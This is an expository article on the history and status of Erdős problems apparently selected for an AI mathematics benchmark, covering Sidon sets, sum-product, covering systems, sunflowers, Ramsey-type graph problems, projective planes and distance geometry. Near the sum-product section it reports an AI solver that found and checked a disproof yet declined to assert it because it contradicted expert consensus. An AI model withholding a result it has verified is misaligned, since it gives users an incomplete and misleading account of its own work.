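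*An upper bound on the size of Sidon sets* (Balogh, Füredi and Roy, 2021) traces the subject to 1932, when Simon Sidon put a question to his fellow student Erdős. Problem #30 asks how large a Sidon set in {1, …, *N*} can be. A Sidon set of *k* numbers has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 distinct differences, all between 1 and *N* − 1. For *N* = 1,000,000 this allows at most 1,414 members. A 1941 proof by Erdős and Turán gives the smaller bound √*N* + *N*^(1/4) + 1, or 1,032 members. In the other direction, James Singer had already constructed Sidon sets with (1 − o(1))√*N* members in 1938.

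The main term, √*N*, has been known since 1941, and #30 is about the error. Erdős conjectured that the excess over √*N* grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*, and wondered whether it might stay bounded, though he thought this was perhaps too optimistic. The best proven bound on the excess is still of order *N*^(1/4), and all the progress has been in lowering its constant factor. Balogh and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.998 after 80 years. According to MathWorld, Carter and colleagues reached 0.98183 in 2025 and then 0.945 in 2026, using a theoretical framework that came out of work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, for the 2026 result. For *N* = 1,000,000, the newest formula gives an upper bound of 1,030 members, two fewer than the 1941 formula.

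Problem #39 asks for an infinite Sidon set that is nearly as dense as the finite ones at every scale. The obvious greedy construction starts with 1 and keeps adding the smallest number that creates no repeated sum, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21, 31, 45 and so on. A new number *x* creates a repeated sum mainly when *x* = *a* + *b* − *c* for three members already chosen. With *k* members there are at most about *k*³ such combinations, so the next member is never much larger than *k*³, and the set has at least about *N*^(1/3) members up to *N*. Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Szemerédi improved this bound by a logarithmic factor in 1981. Ruzsa raised the exponent from 1/3 to √2 − 1, about 0.414, in 1998, and Erdős Problems still listed this as the record in December 2025.

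The conjectured exponent is 1/2. If constants and smaller factors are ignored, the greedy set has 10,000 members up to a trillion, Ruzsa's has about 93,000, and the conjectured set would have close to a million. Erdős proved that no infinite Sidon set can have at least a fixed fraction of √*N* members up to every *N*, so the best possible exponent is just below 1/2. Kohayakawa, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe the possible density of infinite Sidon sets as "not well understood".

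If sums of three members must be different, even the main term is unknown. For #241, Raj Chandra Bose and Sarvadaman Chowla constructed sets with about *N*^(1/3) members in 1962, and Green's upper bound from 2001 is about 1.519 times that. Problem #41 is the three-term version of Erdős's theorem on infinite Sidon sets. John Nash proved the four-term version in 1989 and Sheng Chen proved it for every even number of terms in 1996, so three is the smallest open case.

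### Sums and products (#52)

The first ten whole numbers have only 19 different pair sums, from 2 to 20, but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 have 19 products and 55 sums. The sum–product conjecture is that a large set cannot have both few sums and few products. More precisely, a set of *n* numbers must have at least *n*^(2−o(1)) different sums or at least that many different products. The maximum for each is about *n*²/2.

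People often credit the conjecture to Erdős and Szemerédi, who proved the first results, but it first appeared in a 1976 paper by Erdős alone. He posed it for whole, real and complex numbers, though he cared mainly about whole numbers. József Solymosi raised the proven exponent to 4/3, and later work has improved on this only slightly. The record for real numbers is 4/3 + 10/4407, or about 1.336. The proofs are mostly geometric and combinatorial and use no number theory, so they work for any finite set of real numbers. That seemed natural at the time, and in September 2025 Erdős Problems still carried the remark that there is "likely nothing special about the integers in this question".

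In May 2026, Bloom, Will Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture had prompted them to look again at number fields of large degree, which are number systems formed by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and took one short lemma from it, but they say the main ideas were human.

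Their construction needs numbers called units. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are whole, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal, −1 + √2, has the same form. All its powers are units too, whereas the only units among ordinary whole numbers are 1 and −1. Each *a* + *b*√2 has a companion, *a* − *b*√2. In the fields of degree *d* that the four used, each number has *d* such versions, which can serve as coordinates in *d*-dimensional space. The units then spread out in *d* − 1 independent directions, so there are very many of moderate size.

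The set *A* consists of all products *up*, where *u* is a unit of moderate size and *p* comes from a box of "integers" of the field whose coordinates are all close to some large constant *X*. Multiplying by *u* stretches each coordinate by at most a constant factor, so all sums of two members lie in a box only a constant factor wider in each direction, and there are at most *C*^*d* times as many sums as members. A product of two members is a product of two units times a product of two *p*'s. Two moderate units multiply to another fairly moderate unit, so many of these products coincide, and there are at most |*A*|²/2^*d* distinct products, where |*A*| is the number of members.

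The set has between *X*^*d* and (*CX*)^*d* members, so 2^*d* is a fixed power of |*A*|. This reduces the number of products to |*A*|^(2−*c*), and a large enough *X* keeps the number of sums below that too. Bloom and colleagues estimate that their argument gives a *c* of about 0.00000087, but any fixed positive value is enough to refute the conjecture.

The argument fails for whole numbers because the degree *d* has to grow with the set, roughly like log |*A*|. In any fixed field, 2^*d* is a constant, and saving a constant factor does not contradict the conjecture. Whole numbers are the case *d* = 1, where there are no useful units. A later paper, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026), confirms that this type of construction cannot give a counterexample within a fixed field.

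The real-number result still makes #52 harder to prove, because any proof that reaches exponent 2 must use a property of whole numbers that real numbers lack. Most of the earlier progress came from proofs that work equally well for real numbers.

AI systems have since disproved the version for real numbers too, including in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over R with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026). *An unconditional chain, not asserted* describes a solver that had no hints and no access to earlier work on the problem. It found and checked a construction but declined to assert the result, because the result would contradict "the expert consensus" and was more likely to contain an undetected error.

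### Covering the whole numbers with odd moduli (#7)

A covering system is a finite list of residue classes that together contain every whole number. A residue class is a set such as "all numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 4", and the divisor, here 4, is its modulus. The moduli must all be different and greater than 1, since otherwise the three possible remainders on division by 3 would do. Erdős introduced the idea in 1950 with this example:

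- remainder 0 on division by 2
- remainder 0 on division by 3
- remainder 1 on division by 4
- remainder 3 on division by 8
- remainder 7 on division by 12
- remainder 23 on division by 24

You can check that Erdős's covering system includes every whole number by going through the numbers from 0 to 23, since the pattern then repeats. He used the system to answer a question from Nikolai Romanoff, by finding an arithmetic progression of odd numbers none of which is a prime plus a power of 2.

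The first class in this example covers half of the integers. Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether a covering system could have only odd moduli. Harrington, Sun and Wong (2022), in *Covering systems with odd moduli*, call this arguably the most famous open question about covering systems. Classes with moduli 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 cover fractions of the integers that add up to slightly more than 1, but classes whose moduli share no factor always overlap, so much of that total is double counting.

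Related questions have given way in the last decade or so. Erdős had also asked whether the smallest modulus in a covering system can be as large as you like. Bob Hough proved that it cannot exceed 10^16, and Paul Balister and four co-authors later reduced the limit to 616,000. In 2019 Hough and Pace Nielsen proved that at least one modulus must be divisible by 2 or 3. An odd covering system would therefore need a multiple of 3, and the known methods have not been able to rule that out. (The smaller the prime, the larger the share of all numbers that its classes can cover, which is why the smallest primes cause the most trouble.)

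Bloom's entry states that an odd covering system exists, so one explicit list would prove it. A computer could easily check the list if it were not too long.

### Four over n (#242)

Residue classes are also the main tool for #242, the 1948 Erdős–Straus conjecture that 4/*n* is always a sum of three fractions with numerator 1. For instance, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. *Further verification and empirical evidence for the Erdős-Straus conjecture* (Mihnea and Dumitru, 2025) explains that it is enough to prove the conjecture for primes, because multiplying all three denominators by *k* turns a solution for *p* into one for *kp*.

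For many primes, a formula gives the three fractions. If *n* leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, then *n* + 1 = 4*k* for some whole number *k*, and 4/*n* = 1/*k* + 1/(*kn*). Splitting the last fraction into two gives three fractions. For *n* = 7, this produces 4/7 = 1/2 + 1/14 = 1/2 + 1/15 + 1/210. Louis Mordell collected formulas of this kind that cover every prime except those that leave remainder 1, 121, 169, 289, 361 or 529 on division by 840.

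Those six remainders are the squares of 1, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. Mordell's formulas do not cover them because the formulas work only for remainders that are not squares. *Solutions to Diophantine equation of Erdős–Straus Conjecture* (2018) notes that no collection of such formulas can cover every *n*, because 1 is a square whatever you divide by. Individual primes in the six classes can still have solutions. The smallest of these primes is 1009, and 4/1009 = 1/253 + 1/85,096 + 1/1,974,822,872.

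Weisstein's *Erdős-Straus Conjecture* lists computer checks of such cases up to 10^14 in 1999, 10^17 in 2014 and 10^18 in 2025. Trybushnyi's *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets* (2026) cites a heuristic that gives a theoretical reason to expect no exceptions. In it, a prime *p* is an exception with probability exp(−(log *p*)³/4), which is very small for any *p* beyond 10^18.

There is still no proof. In 1970 Robert Vaughan showed that the number of exceptions up to *N* is at most *N* exp(−*c*(log *N*)^(2/3)), which remained the best bound for more than fifty years. Under this bound, exceptions become a vanishing fraction of all numbers, but there could still be infinitely many of them, since the bound eventually exceeds *N*^0.99. In November 2026, after Bloom had made his selection, Trybushnyi improved the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4, which still allows infinitely many exceptions.

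Pomerance and Weingartner (2025), in *Exceptions to the Erdős–Straus–Schinzel conjecture*, studied the same question for *m*/*n* instead of 4/*n*, where the conjecture allows exceptions for small *n*. They proved that for every *m* above 6.52 billion, three fractions are not enough for some prime *n* between *m*² and 2*m*², and their calculations suggest the same for every *m* above 19. A proof of #242 therefore cannot work for all numerators and all *n* at once.

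### How much effort the histories show

When Bloom chose these six problems, mathematicians had been working on all of them, or on the questions behind them, for about fifty years or more. For each problem, several people had published partial results, and the obstacle that stopped them can be identified.

Long effort is weaker evidence about whether a conjecture is true. The sum–product conjecture over the real numbers was false despite half a century of supporting results. Long effort also doesn't guarantee that the eventual proof will be long, and #28 is so poorly understood that we have little basis for guessing how long its proof would be.

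The six are among the best-known problems in the table, though, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Much less work is recorded on Problem #773, which concerns Sidon sets of squares. The squares as a whole are not a Sidon set, since 1 + 49 = 25 + 25. Noga Alon and Erdős posed the problem in 1985 and used random selection to show that some *N*^(2/3−o(1)) of the first *N* squares form a Sidon set. There are about *N*² coincidences among the sums of two squares, up to small factors, and each involves four squares. If you keep each square with probability *N*^(−1/3), about *N*^(2/3) squares and about *N*^(2/3) coincidences remain. If you keep slightly fewer squares, the coincidences become rarer than the squares, so you can delete one square from each coincidence and still have most of the squares left.

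Hanno Lefmann and Torsten Thiele removed the o(1) in 1995, and as of December 2025 Erdős Problems listed no later result. The upper bound, also from 1985, is *N*/(log *N*)^(1/4) up to a constant. For a million squares, the two bounds are roughly 10,000 and 500,000, ignoring constants. So the best known construction hardly uses the fact that the numbers are squares, and the entry shows no sign of a sustained attempt to improve it. With only two teams listed in forty years, #773 would barely meet the past-effort requirement for the lowest tier of FrontierMath: Open Problems.

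## The chosen problems about graphs, set systems and geometry

The other 31 conjectures are about graphs, families of finite sets, finite geometries, points in space and, in one case, the total length of sets of real numbers. The histories below stop in August 2026, when all 31 were open. (AI systems have settled some of them since, starting with #74, #548 and #571.)

The table simplifies the one-line descriptions by Adamczewski and Bloom and needs a few terms:

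- A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. In an independent set, no two are joined.
- ex(*n*;*G*) is the largest number of edges that a graph on *n* vertices can have without containing the graph *G*.
- The Ramsey number *R*(*n*) is the smallest number of points with the following property: if you join every two of them by a red or blue edge, some *n* of the points have only edges of one colour between them.
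- The *n*-dimensional cube, as a graph, has 2^*n* corners as its vertices and the cube's edges as its edges.
- A finite projective plane is a finite system of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If each line has *q* + 1 points, the plane has order *q*.

| Group | Problem | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs and hypergraphs | #23 | Deleting at most *n*² edges is enough to make any triangle-free graph on 5*n* vertices bipartite |
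| | #61 | For every graph *H* there is a *c* > 0 such that every *n*-vertex graph without *H* has a clique or independent set of *n*^*c* vertices |
| | #74 | However slowly *f*(*n*) grows, some graph has infinite chromatic number although deleting *f*(*n*) edges makes any *n*-vertex part of it bipartite |
| | #86 | Slightly more than half of the edges of the *n*-dimensional cube always contain a ring of four edges |
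| | #128 | If any half or more of a graph's *n* vertices have more than *n*²/50 edges among them, the graph contains a triangle |
| | #181 | The Ramsey number of the *n*-dimensional cube is ≪ 2^*n* |
| | #184 | The edges of any *n*-vertex graph split into O(*n*) cycles and single edges |
| | #548 | An *n*-vertex graph with at least (*k* − 1)*n*/2 + 1 edges contains every tree on *k* + 1 vertices |
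| | #564 | If you colour triples of points instead of pairs, the Ramsey number is at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) for some *c* > 0 |
| | #571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to but not including 2, some bipartite *G* has ex(*n*;*G*) ≍ *n*^α |
| | #583 | The edges of any connected *n*-vertex graph split into at most *n*/2 paths, rounded up |
| | #595 | Some infinite graph has no clique of four vertices and is not a union of countably many triangle-free graphs |
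| | #713, part 1 | For every bipartite *G* with at least two edges, ex(*n*;*G*) ∼ *cn*^α for some *c* > 0 and some α from 1 up to but not including 2 |
| | #713, part 2 | Every such α is a fraction |
| | #714 | If *G* consists of two groups of *r* vertices and all *r*² edges between them, ex(*n*;*G*) ≫ *n*^(2−1/*r*) |
| | #812, part 1 | *R*(*n* + 1) exceeds *R*(*n*) by at least a fixed percentage for all large *n* |
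| Set systems | #20 | Any *c*^*n* different sets of *n* elements include a sunflower with *k* petals, where *c* depends only on *k* |
| | #1020 | The largest family of *r*-element sets without *k* disjoint members is one of two obvious families |
| Finite projective planes | #723 | The order of a finite projective plane is always a power of a prime |
| | #1159 | For some constant *C*, every finite projective plane has a set of points that meets each line in at least 1 and at most *C* points |
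| Points and distances | #89 | Any *n* points in the plane have ≫ *n*/√(log *n*) different distances between them |
| | #97 | Every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it |
| | #101 | If no five of *n* points lie on a line, only o(*n*²) lines contain exactly four of them |
| | #104 | Only o(*n*²) circles of radius 1 pass through three or more of *n* points |
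| | #107 | Any 2^(*n*−2) + 1 points, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex *n*-gon, and fewer points are not always enough |
| | #213 | For every *n* ≥ 4 there are *n* points with whole-number distances, no three on a line and no four on a circle |
| | #508, three entries | The plane needs exactly 5 colours; exactly 6; exactly 7 |
| | #1083 | In *d* ≥ 3 dimensions, the smallest possible number of different distances between *n* points is *n*^(2/*d*−o(1)) |
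| Measure theory | #120 | For every infinite set *A* of real numbers, some set of positive total length contains no stretched and shifted copy of *A* |

### Sunflowers (#20)

A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair has the same intersection. The sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 6, 7} form a sunflower with three petals, because any two share only the element 1. Three disjoint sets also count. Erdős and Richard Rado introduced the idea in 1960 and conjectured that, for a fixed number of petals, *c*^*n* sets of size *n* are enough to force a sunflower. In *On the combinatorial problems which I would most like to see solved* (1981), Erdős put this conjecture first among his three favourite problems on set systems. He offered $1,000 for the case of three petals alone, which he expected to contain the whole difficulty.

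A family of at least 2^*n* sets of size *n* can avoid a three-petal sunflower. One example, given *n* pairs of points, is the family of all sets that contain exactly one point from each pair. For any three of these sets, there is a pair from which two sets contain the same point and the third contains the other. The shared point is in the intersection of those two sets but not in the other two pairwise intersections, so the three sets don't form a sunflower.

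The 1960 upper bound has a short proof, which the journal page for *Coding for Sunflowers* outlines. Given *m* sets of size *n*, any three disjoint ones form a sunflower. If no three are disjoint, you can pick one or two disjoint sets that every other set meets. These contain at most 2*n* elements, so one of those elements belongs to at least *m*/(2*n*) of the sets. Removing it leaves sets of size *n* − 1, and you can repeat the argument. After *n* rounds, this shows that any collection of more than *n*! × 2^*n* sets contains a sunflower. Erdös' Problems on Graphs' *Unavoidable stars* also records this bound. For *n* = 10 it is about 3.7 billion sets, while the construction above has 1,024. To prove the conjecture, you would have to lose only a constant factor in each round instead of a factor of about *n*.

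Improvements were slight for nearly six decades, until Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the loss to roughly log *n* per round in 2019. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Begin to Tame Wild ‘Sunflower’ Problem* describes the advance. Somewhat simplified, they split all the elements at random into three parts. If no small group of elements belongs to too many of the sets, each part probably contains a whole set, and those three sets are disjoint. If some small group belongs to too many sets, they keep only the sets that contain it, remove the group from those sets and start again.

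*The Story of Sunflowers* (Rao, 2025) gives a short proof of the best known bounds for robust sunflowers, the stronger structure that this method finds. Unfortunately, log *n* is the true answer for robust sunflowers, up to small factors. Take 1,000 blocks of ten points and all 10^1000 sets that contain exactly one point from each block. A random third of the points misses any given block with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, so it usually misses about 17 blocks and therefore contains none of the sets. But the collection has many ordinary sunflowers, since any three sets that have three different points in every block are disjoint. A proof of the conjecture has to find sunflowers that random splitting misses.

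### Graphs without a given pattern (#61)

Erdős and András Hajnal also asked how much order a restriction forces on a large structure. Without a restriction, very little order is guaranteed. Nguyen's *Notes on recent work on the Erdős–Hajnal conjecture* gives the two classical bounds: every *n*-vertex graph has a clique or independent set of at least ½ log₂ *n* vertices, and a typical graph has none with 2 log₂ *n* vertices. For a million vertices, the guaranteed size is 10, and a typical graph has none of size 40.

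Another conjecture, which *The Erdös-Hajnal Conjecture* (2016) dates to 1989, concerns graphs that don't contain a given graph *H* as an induced subgraph, meaning that no set of their vertices has the same pairs joined and the same pairs not joined as in *H*. The conjecture is that every such graph with *n* vertices has a clique or independent set of at least *n*^*c* vertices, where *c* > 0 depends only on *H*.

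You can check this by hand when *H* is a path of three vertices. In a graph without it, two neighbours of the same vertex must be neighbours of each other, so the graph is made up of separate cliques. Either some clique has at least √*n* vertices, or there are at least √*n* cliques and taking one vertex from each gives an independent set. So *c* = 1/2 works, and a graph with a million vertices must have a clique or independent set of at least 1,000.

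For general *H*, Erdős and Hajnal proved a lower bound of 2^(*c*√(log *n*)), which grows faster than any power of log *n* but much more slowly than any power of *n*. Squaring the size of the guaranteed set requires raising *n* to the fourth power under this bound, whereas the conjecture would only require squaring *n*. The first improvement for all *H* came more than thirty years later and only added a factor of log log *n* under the square root. It is due to Matija Bucić, Tung Nguyen, Alex Scott and Paul Seymour, according to a talk announcement from the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group.

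Most of the other progress concerns special cases. Noga Alon, János Pach and József Solymosi showed that it is enough to prove the conjecture for "prime" graphs *H*, those you cannot build by replacing a vertex of one smaller graph with another smaller graph. In *Induced subgraph density. IV. New graphs with the Erdős-Hajnal property*, Nguyen, Scott and Seymour say they were the first to prove it for any prime graph with more than five vertices, and they did so for infinitely many. But their method requires *H* to have special features, such as a vertex with only one neighbour in each of its prime pieces.

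In *Induced subgraph density. VI. Bounded VC-dimension* (2023), Nguyen, Scott and Seymour restricted the large graph instead of *H*. VC-dimension measures how varied the neighbourhoods in a graph can be. It is at least *d* if there are *d* vertices such that, for every subset of them, some vertex is joined to everything in that subset and to none of the rest of the *d* vertices. They proved that graphs of bounded VC-dimension always have a clique or independent set of size *n*^*c*. This does not settle #61, because forbidding *H* does not generally bound the VC-dimension. For example, triangle-free graphs can have arbitrarily large VC-dimension.

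Scott (2024) wrote in *Recent work on the Erdős-Hajnal Conjecture* that the conjecture "looks far out of reach". This is unusually direct evidence of its difficulty, since Scott had helped to prove much of what was known.

### Graphs that avoid a bipartite graph (#713 and #714)

How many edges can a graph on *n* vertices have before it must contain a given graph *G*? If *G* needs at least three colours, a theorem from the 1940s gives the answer up to a small error. For a triangle, it is about *n*²/4. If *G* is bipartite, meaning two colours are enough, the theorem shows only that the answer is a vanishing fraction of *n*² as *n* grows. In Erdös' Problems on Graphs, the entry *Turán number for bipartite graphs is a rational power of n* describes the bipartite case as the only one the general theorems miss. Füredi and Simonovits survey the large literature on this case in *The history of bipartite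 extremal graph problems*.

Suppose *G* is a ring of four vertices. In a graph that doesn't contain *G*, any two vertices have at most one common neighbour. A vertex with *d* neighbours is a common neighbour of about *d*²/2 pairs. If each of the *n* vertices has about *d* neighbours, this gives about *nd*²/2 pairs in total, which cannot exceed the number of pairs in the graph, about *n*²/2. So *d* is at most about √*n*, and the graph has at most about *n*^(3/2)/2 edges.

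The ring of four is the case *r* = 2 of #714, in which *G* consists of two groups of *r* vertices and all the edges between them. The same counting shows that ex(*n*;*G*) ≪ *n*^(2−1/*r*) for every *r*. The conjecture is that this bound has the right order of magnitude, and proving it requires finding graphs with that many edges.

For *r* = 2, the points and lines of a finite projective plane provide one. The graph has a vertex for each point and each line, and an edge between a point and a line if the point lies on the line. A ring of four would require two points that both lie on the same two lines, which is impossible. For *r* = 3, William Brown found a construction in 1966 that joins points at a fixed "distance" from each other in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. It works because three spheres of the same size share at most two points.

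The next case needs *n*^(7/4) edges, but the best known graphs have only about *n*^(5/3), no more than Brown's. Algebraic constructions from the 1990s reach *n*^(7/4), but four of their vertices can have up to six common neighbours, and the problem allows only three. *Extremal Graph Theory*, in Erdös' Problems on Graphs, lists this case as a separate problem and credits the general question to Kazimierz Zarankiewicz rather than Erdős.

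Problem #713 asks whether, for every bipartite graph *G*, ex(*n*;*G*) is asymptotic to a constant times a power of *n*, and whether the exponent is always rational. According to *Problem #713*, Erdős sometimes asked only for the right order of magnitude, so Bloom chose the stronger version. The question is open even for some simple graphs. For a cycle of six vertices, the exponent is 4/3, but nobody knows the constant, or whether there is one. For a cycle of eight, even the exponent is unknown, because the proven lower bound is of order *n*^(6/5) and the upper bound is of order *n*^(5/4). A proof of the first part would have to show that ex(*n*;*G*) has this form without first calculating it for each graph.

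### Finite projective planes (#723 and #1159)

The smallest projective plane has seven points. They can be numbered from 0 to 6 so that {0, 1, 3} is a line and repeatedly adding 1 to each number, with 0 following 6, gives the other six lines. The second line is {1, 2, 4}, and the last is {6, 0, 2}. Any two points lie on exactly one line because the differences between 0, 1 and 3, counted around the circle of seven, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, once each. In a Sidon set, too, no difference repeats, and James Singer obtained his Sidon sets of 1938 from larger planes of this kind.

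A plane of order *q* has *q*² + *q* + 1 points, so the seven-point plane has order 2. In 1906, Oswald Veblen and William Bussey constructed planes of every prime-power order using finite fields (finite number systems in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Finite fields exist only in prime-power sizes, so the construction gives no other orders. Problem #723 is the conjecture that no other orders are possible.

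Richard Bruck and Herbert Ryser proved the main general result in 1949. If *q* leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 4 and a plane of order *q* exists, then *q* is a sum of two squares. This rules out 6, 14, 21 and infinitely many other orders, but not 10, which is 1 + 9. Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz excluded order 10 in 1989 with an enormous computer search for a way to fit together 111 lines of 11 points each.

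Order 12 is the smallest undecided case. The theorem of Bruck and Ryser does not apply to it, because 12 is divisible by 4, and the search would be far larger. A proof of #723 also cannot assume that a plane has coordinates from a field, since only one of the four planes of order 9 comes from the field with nine elements. It must therefore rule out planes with no familiar algebraic structure. A disproof could be a single list of 157 lines for order 12, which a computer could check quickly.

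Problem #1159 also concerns every finite projective plane, including any that nobody has discovered.

### The happy ending problem (#107)

In the early 1930s Esther Klein noticed that any five points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex quadrilateral. Four points are not enough, since one may lie inside the triangle formed by the others. Klein then asked how many points would force a convex polygon with more corners. Erdős worked on this question with George Szekeres, and named it the happy ending problem because Klein and Szekeres married, in 1937 according to Whitty.

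One can prove Klein's observation by imagining a rubber band pulled tight around the five points. Wikipedia's *Happy ending problem* begins with the easy case, in which the band touches at least four of the points. Any four points it touches form a convex quadrilateral.

Otherwise the band is a triangle *ABC* with the other two points, *D* and *E*, inside it. Draw the line through *D* and *E*. Two corners of the triangle must be on the same side of it, say *A* and *B*. Then *A*, *B*, *D* and *E* form a convex quadrilateral, because none of them lies in the triangle formed by the other three:

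- *A* and *B* are corners of the rubber band, so no triangle of other points contains them.
- The triangle *ABE* touches the line *DE* only at *E*, because *A* and *B* are both on one side of the line. So it doesn't contain *D*.
- For the same reason, the triangle *ABD* doesn't contain *E*.

For instance, let *A* = (0, 0), *B* = (10, 0), *C* = (5, 10), *D* = (4, 3) and *E* = (6, 4). The line through *D* and *E* passes above *A* and *B* and below *C*. The points *A*, *B*, *E* and *D*, in that order, are the corners of a convex quadrilateral.

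Erdős and Szekeres conjectured that the smallest number of points sufficient for a convex *n*-gon is 2^(*n*−2) + 1, which gives 5, 9, 17 and 33 for *n* = 4 to 7. They constructed sets of 2^(*n*−2) points without a convex *n*-gon, so the number cannot be smaller. The formula is correct up to *n* = 6, according to *The Happy Ending problem* from Erdös' Problems on Graphs. Endre Makai and Paul Turán proved the pentagon case. Szekeres and Lindsay Peters settled the hexagon case by computer in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Puzzle of Clever Connections Nears a Happy End*.

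The first general upper bound, from 1935, grows roughly like 4^*n* and guarantees a convex heptagon only from 253 points. It was proved by finding a "cup" or a "cap", a chain of *n* points that curves steadily upwards or downwards. The bound is exact for cups and caps, so any substantial improvement has to use polygons that combine both kinds of chain. No improvement over the next eighty years brought the base of the exponential below 4. In 2017 Andrew Suk lowered the bound to 2^(*n*+o(*n*)), and four other mathematicians later reduced the o(*n*) term to about √(*n* log *n*).

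The growth rate is therefore settled, but #107 asks for the exact formula. These results are too imprecise to determine even whether 33 points guarantee a heptagon. Erdős was confident of the answer, and Erdős Problems notes that he offered $500 for a proof but only $100 for a disproof.

### Distinct distances (#89)

The distinct distances problem of 1946 is also nearly solved. The points of a square grid have unusually few different distances between them because many of the distances coincide. For example, two points five steps apart in a row are as far apart as two points separated by three columns and four rows, since 3² + 4² = 5². Squared distances in a grid are sums of two squares, which become gradually rarer among larger numbers, so a grid of *n* points has only about *n*/√(log *n*) different distances. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of *n* points has fewer by more than a constant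 factor.

Erdős proved a lower bound of order √*n*. Leo Moser raised it to *n*^(2/3) in 1952, and no one improved on that for thirty years. According to Erdős Problems, Larry Guth and Nets Katz later came close to the conjecture with a bound of *n*/log *n*. For a million points, their bound is about 3.7 times smaller than the conjectured one, ignoring constants.

Their proof counts coincidences, meaning choices of two pairs of points that are the same distance apart. If there are *D* different distances, about *n*² ordered pairs of points fall into *D* groups. The number of coincidences is smallest when the groups are equal in size, so it is at least about *n*⁴/*D*. Guth and Katz showed that it is at most of order *n*³ log *n*, so *D* is at least of order *n*/log *n*. The square grid has of order *n*³ log *n* coincidences because some distances occur far more often than others, so counting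 coincidences more accurately cannot close the gap. In three or more dimensions (#1083), even the exponent of *n* is unproven.

### Colouring the plane (#508)

Soifer's *Breakthrough in My Favorite Open Problem of Mathematics* dates the plane-colouring problem to November 1950, when Edward Nelson was 18. It quotes Erdős saying in 1992 that he could not afford to offer prizes for other people's problems: "If it were mine, I would offer $250 for it."

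At least three colours are needed, because the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 must all differ. Three are not enough, though. Two such triangles that share a side form a diamond. With only three colours, its two far tips must have the same colour, because each differs from both ends of the shared side. A second diamond can share one of these tips and be turned until the other two tips are exactly 1 apart. Those two tips then both have the colour of the shared tip, which the rule forbids.

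The upper bound comes from covering the plane with hexagons slightly less than 1 across. Cut the Knot's *Chromatic Number of the Plane* shows how to give a hexagon and its six neighbours seven different colours and repeat this patch across the plane. Two points in the same hexagon are then less than 1 apart, and two points in different hexagons of the same colour are more than 1 apart.

The lower bound stayed at 4 until 2018, when Aubrey de Grey constructed a set of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four colours, in *The chromatic number of the plane is at least 5*. Others soon found smaller examples, including one with 509 points by March 2020, according to MathWorld's *Hadwiger-Nelson Problem*. Five colours are enough for all of these sets, including de Grey's.

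Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved in 1951 that if the plane needs six colours, then some finite set of points also needs six. But the theorem puts no limit on the size of this set, and checking every colouring quickly gets harder as the set grows. Nobody has found a way to paint the plane with six colours either, and no finite computation can show that one exists. After more than seventy years, all three answers on Bloom's list were still possible.

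### Geometry problems with shorter records

Some of the geometry problems have attracted much less published work. In #97, Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. He had first conjectured a stronger version, with three vertices instead of four. Ludwig Danzer found a counterexample to that version with nine vertices, and Peter Fishburn and James Reeds found one with 20 vertices in which the distance is the same for every vertex, according to *Problem #97*.

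Erdős's guess about #101 was wrong too. Each line through exactly four of the points accounts for six pairs of points, so there are at most about *n*²/12 such lines. Branko Grünbaum constructed an example with about *n*^(3/2) lines, and Erdős speculated that this was the right order. József Solymosi and Miloš Stojaković showed in 2013 that *n*^(2−o(1)) is possible. The conjecture that the number is o(*n*²) may still be true, but a proof cannot improve on *n*² by a fixed power of *n*, which rules out many standard arguments. For #104, on circles of radius 1, the best upper bound is still of order *n*² and comes from simply counting pairs, while the best construction has about *n*^(3/2) circles.

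Problem #213, on whole-number distances, is probably false as Bloom's entry states it. Norman Anning and Erdős proved in 1945 that no infinite set of this kind exists. If *A*, *B* and *C* are three of the points, not on a line, then for any other point *P*, the difference between its distances to *A* and *B* is a whole number no larger than the distance from *A* to *B*. So *P* lies on one of finitely many curves. It also lies on one of finitely many curves given by *B* and *C*, and the two families cross in only finitely many places.

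That argument allows finite sets of any size. The largest known example has seven points, according to *Problem #213*. In 2020 Kenneth Ascher, Lucas Braune and Amos Turchet showed that the size has a fixed upper limit if a conjecture by Enrico Bombieri and Serge Lang is true. Such a limit would disprove the entry, but a model gets no credit for a disproof that depends on an unproved conjecture. In *Some combinatorial and metric problems in geometry*, Erdős asked several other questions about points with no three on a line and no four on a circle.

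### Which areas of mathematics the list covers

Of the 68 conjectures, 37 (54%) are about whole numbers, 20 (29%) are about graphs, set systems and finite planes, and 10 (15%) are about points and distances. The remaining one, #120, is in measure theory. Counting #508 and #713 only once each leaves 65 problems, and the first three shares become 57%, 29% and 12%.

The boundary between number theory and combinatorics is rather arbitrary. Fourteen of the whole-number problems concern sums, progressions, colourings and Sidon sets, and many mathematicians would call these combinatorics. If they are counted that way, combinatorics makes up half of the list and number theory about a third.

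The list has no problems from topology, group theory, differential equations or mathematical physics, and none about algebraic geometry for its own sake. Epoch AI warns that the benchmark does not sample all fields of mathematics, and that progress on it may not carry over to the rest. The list is therefore best suited to measuring how well AI systems handle questions with elementary statements.

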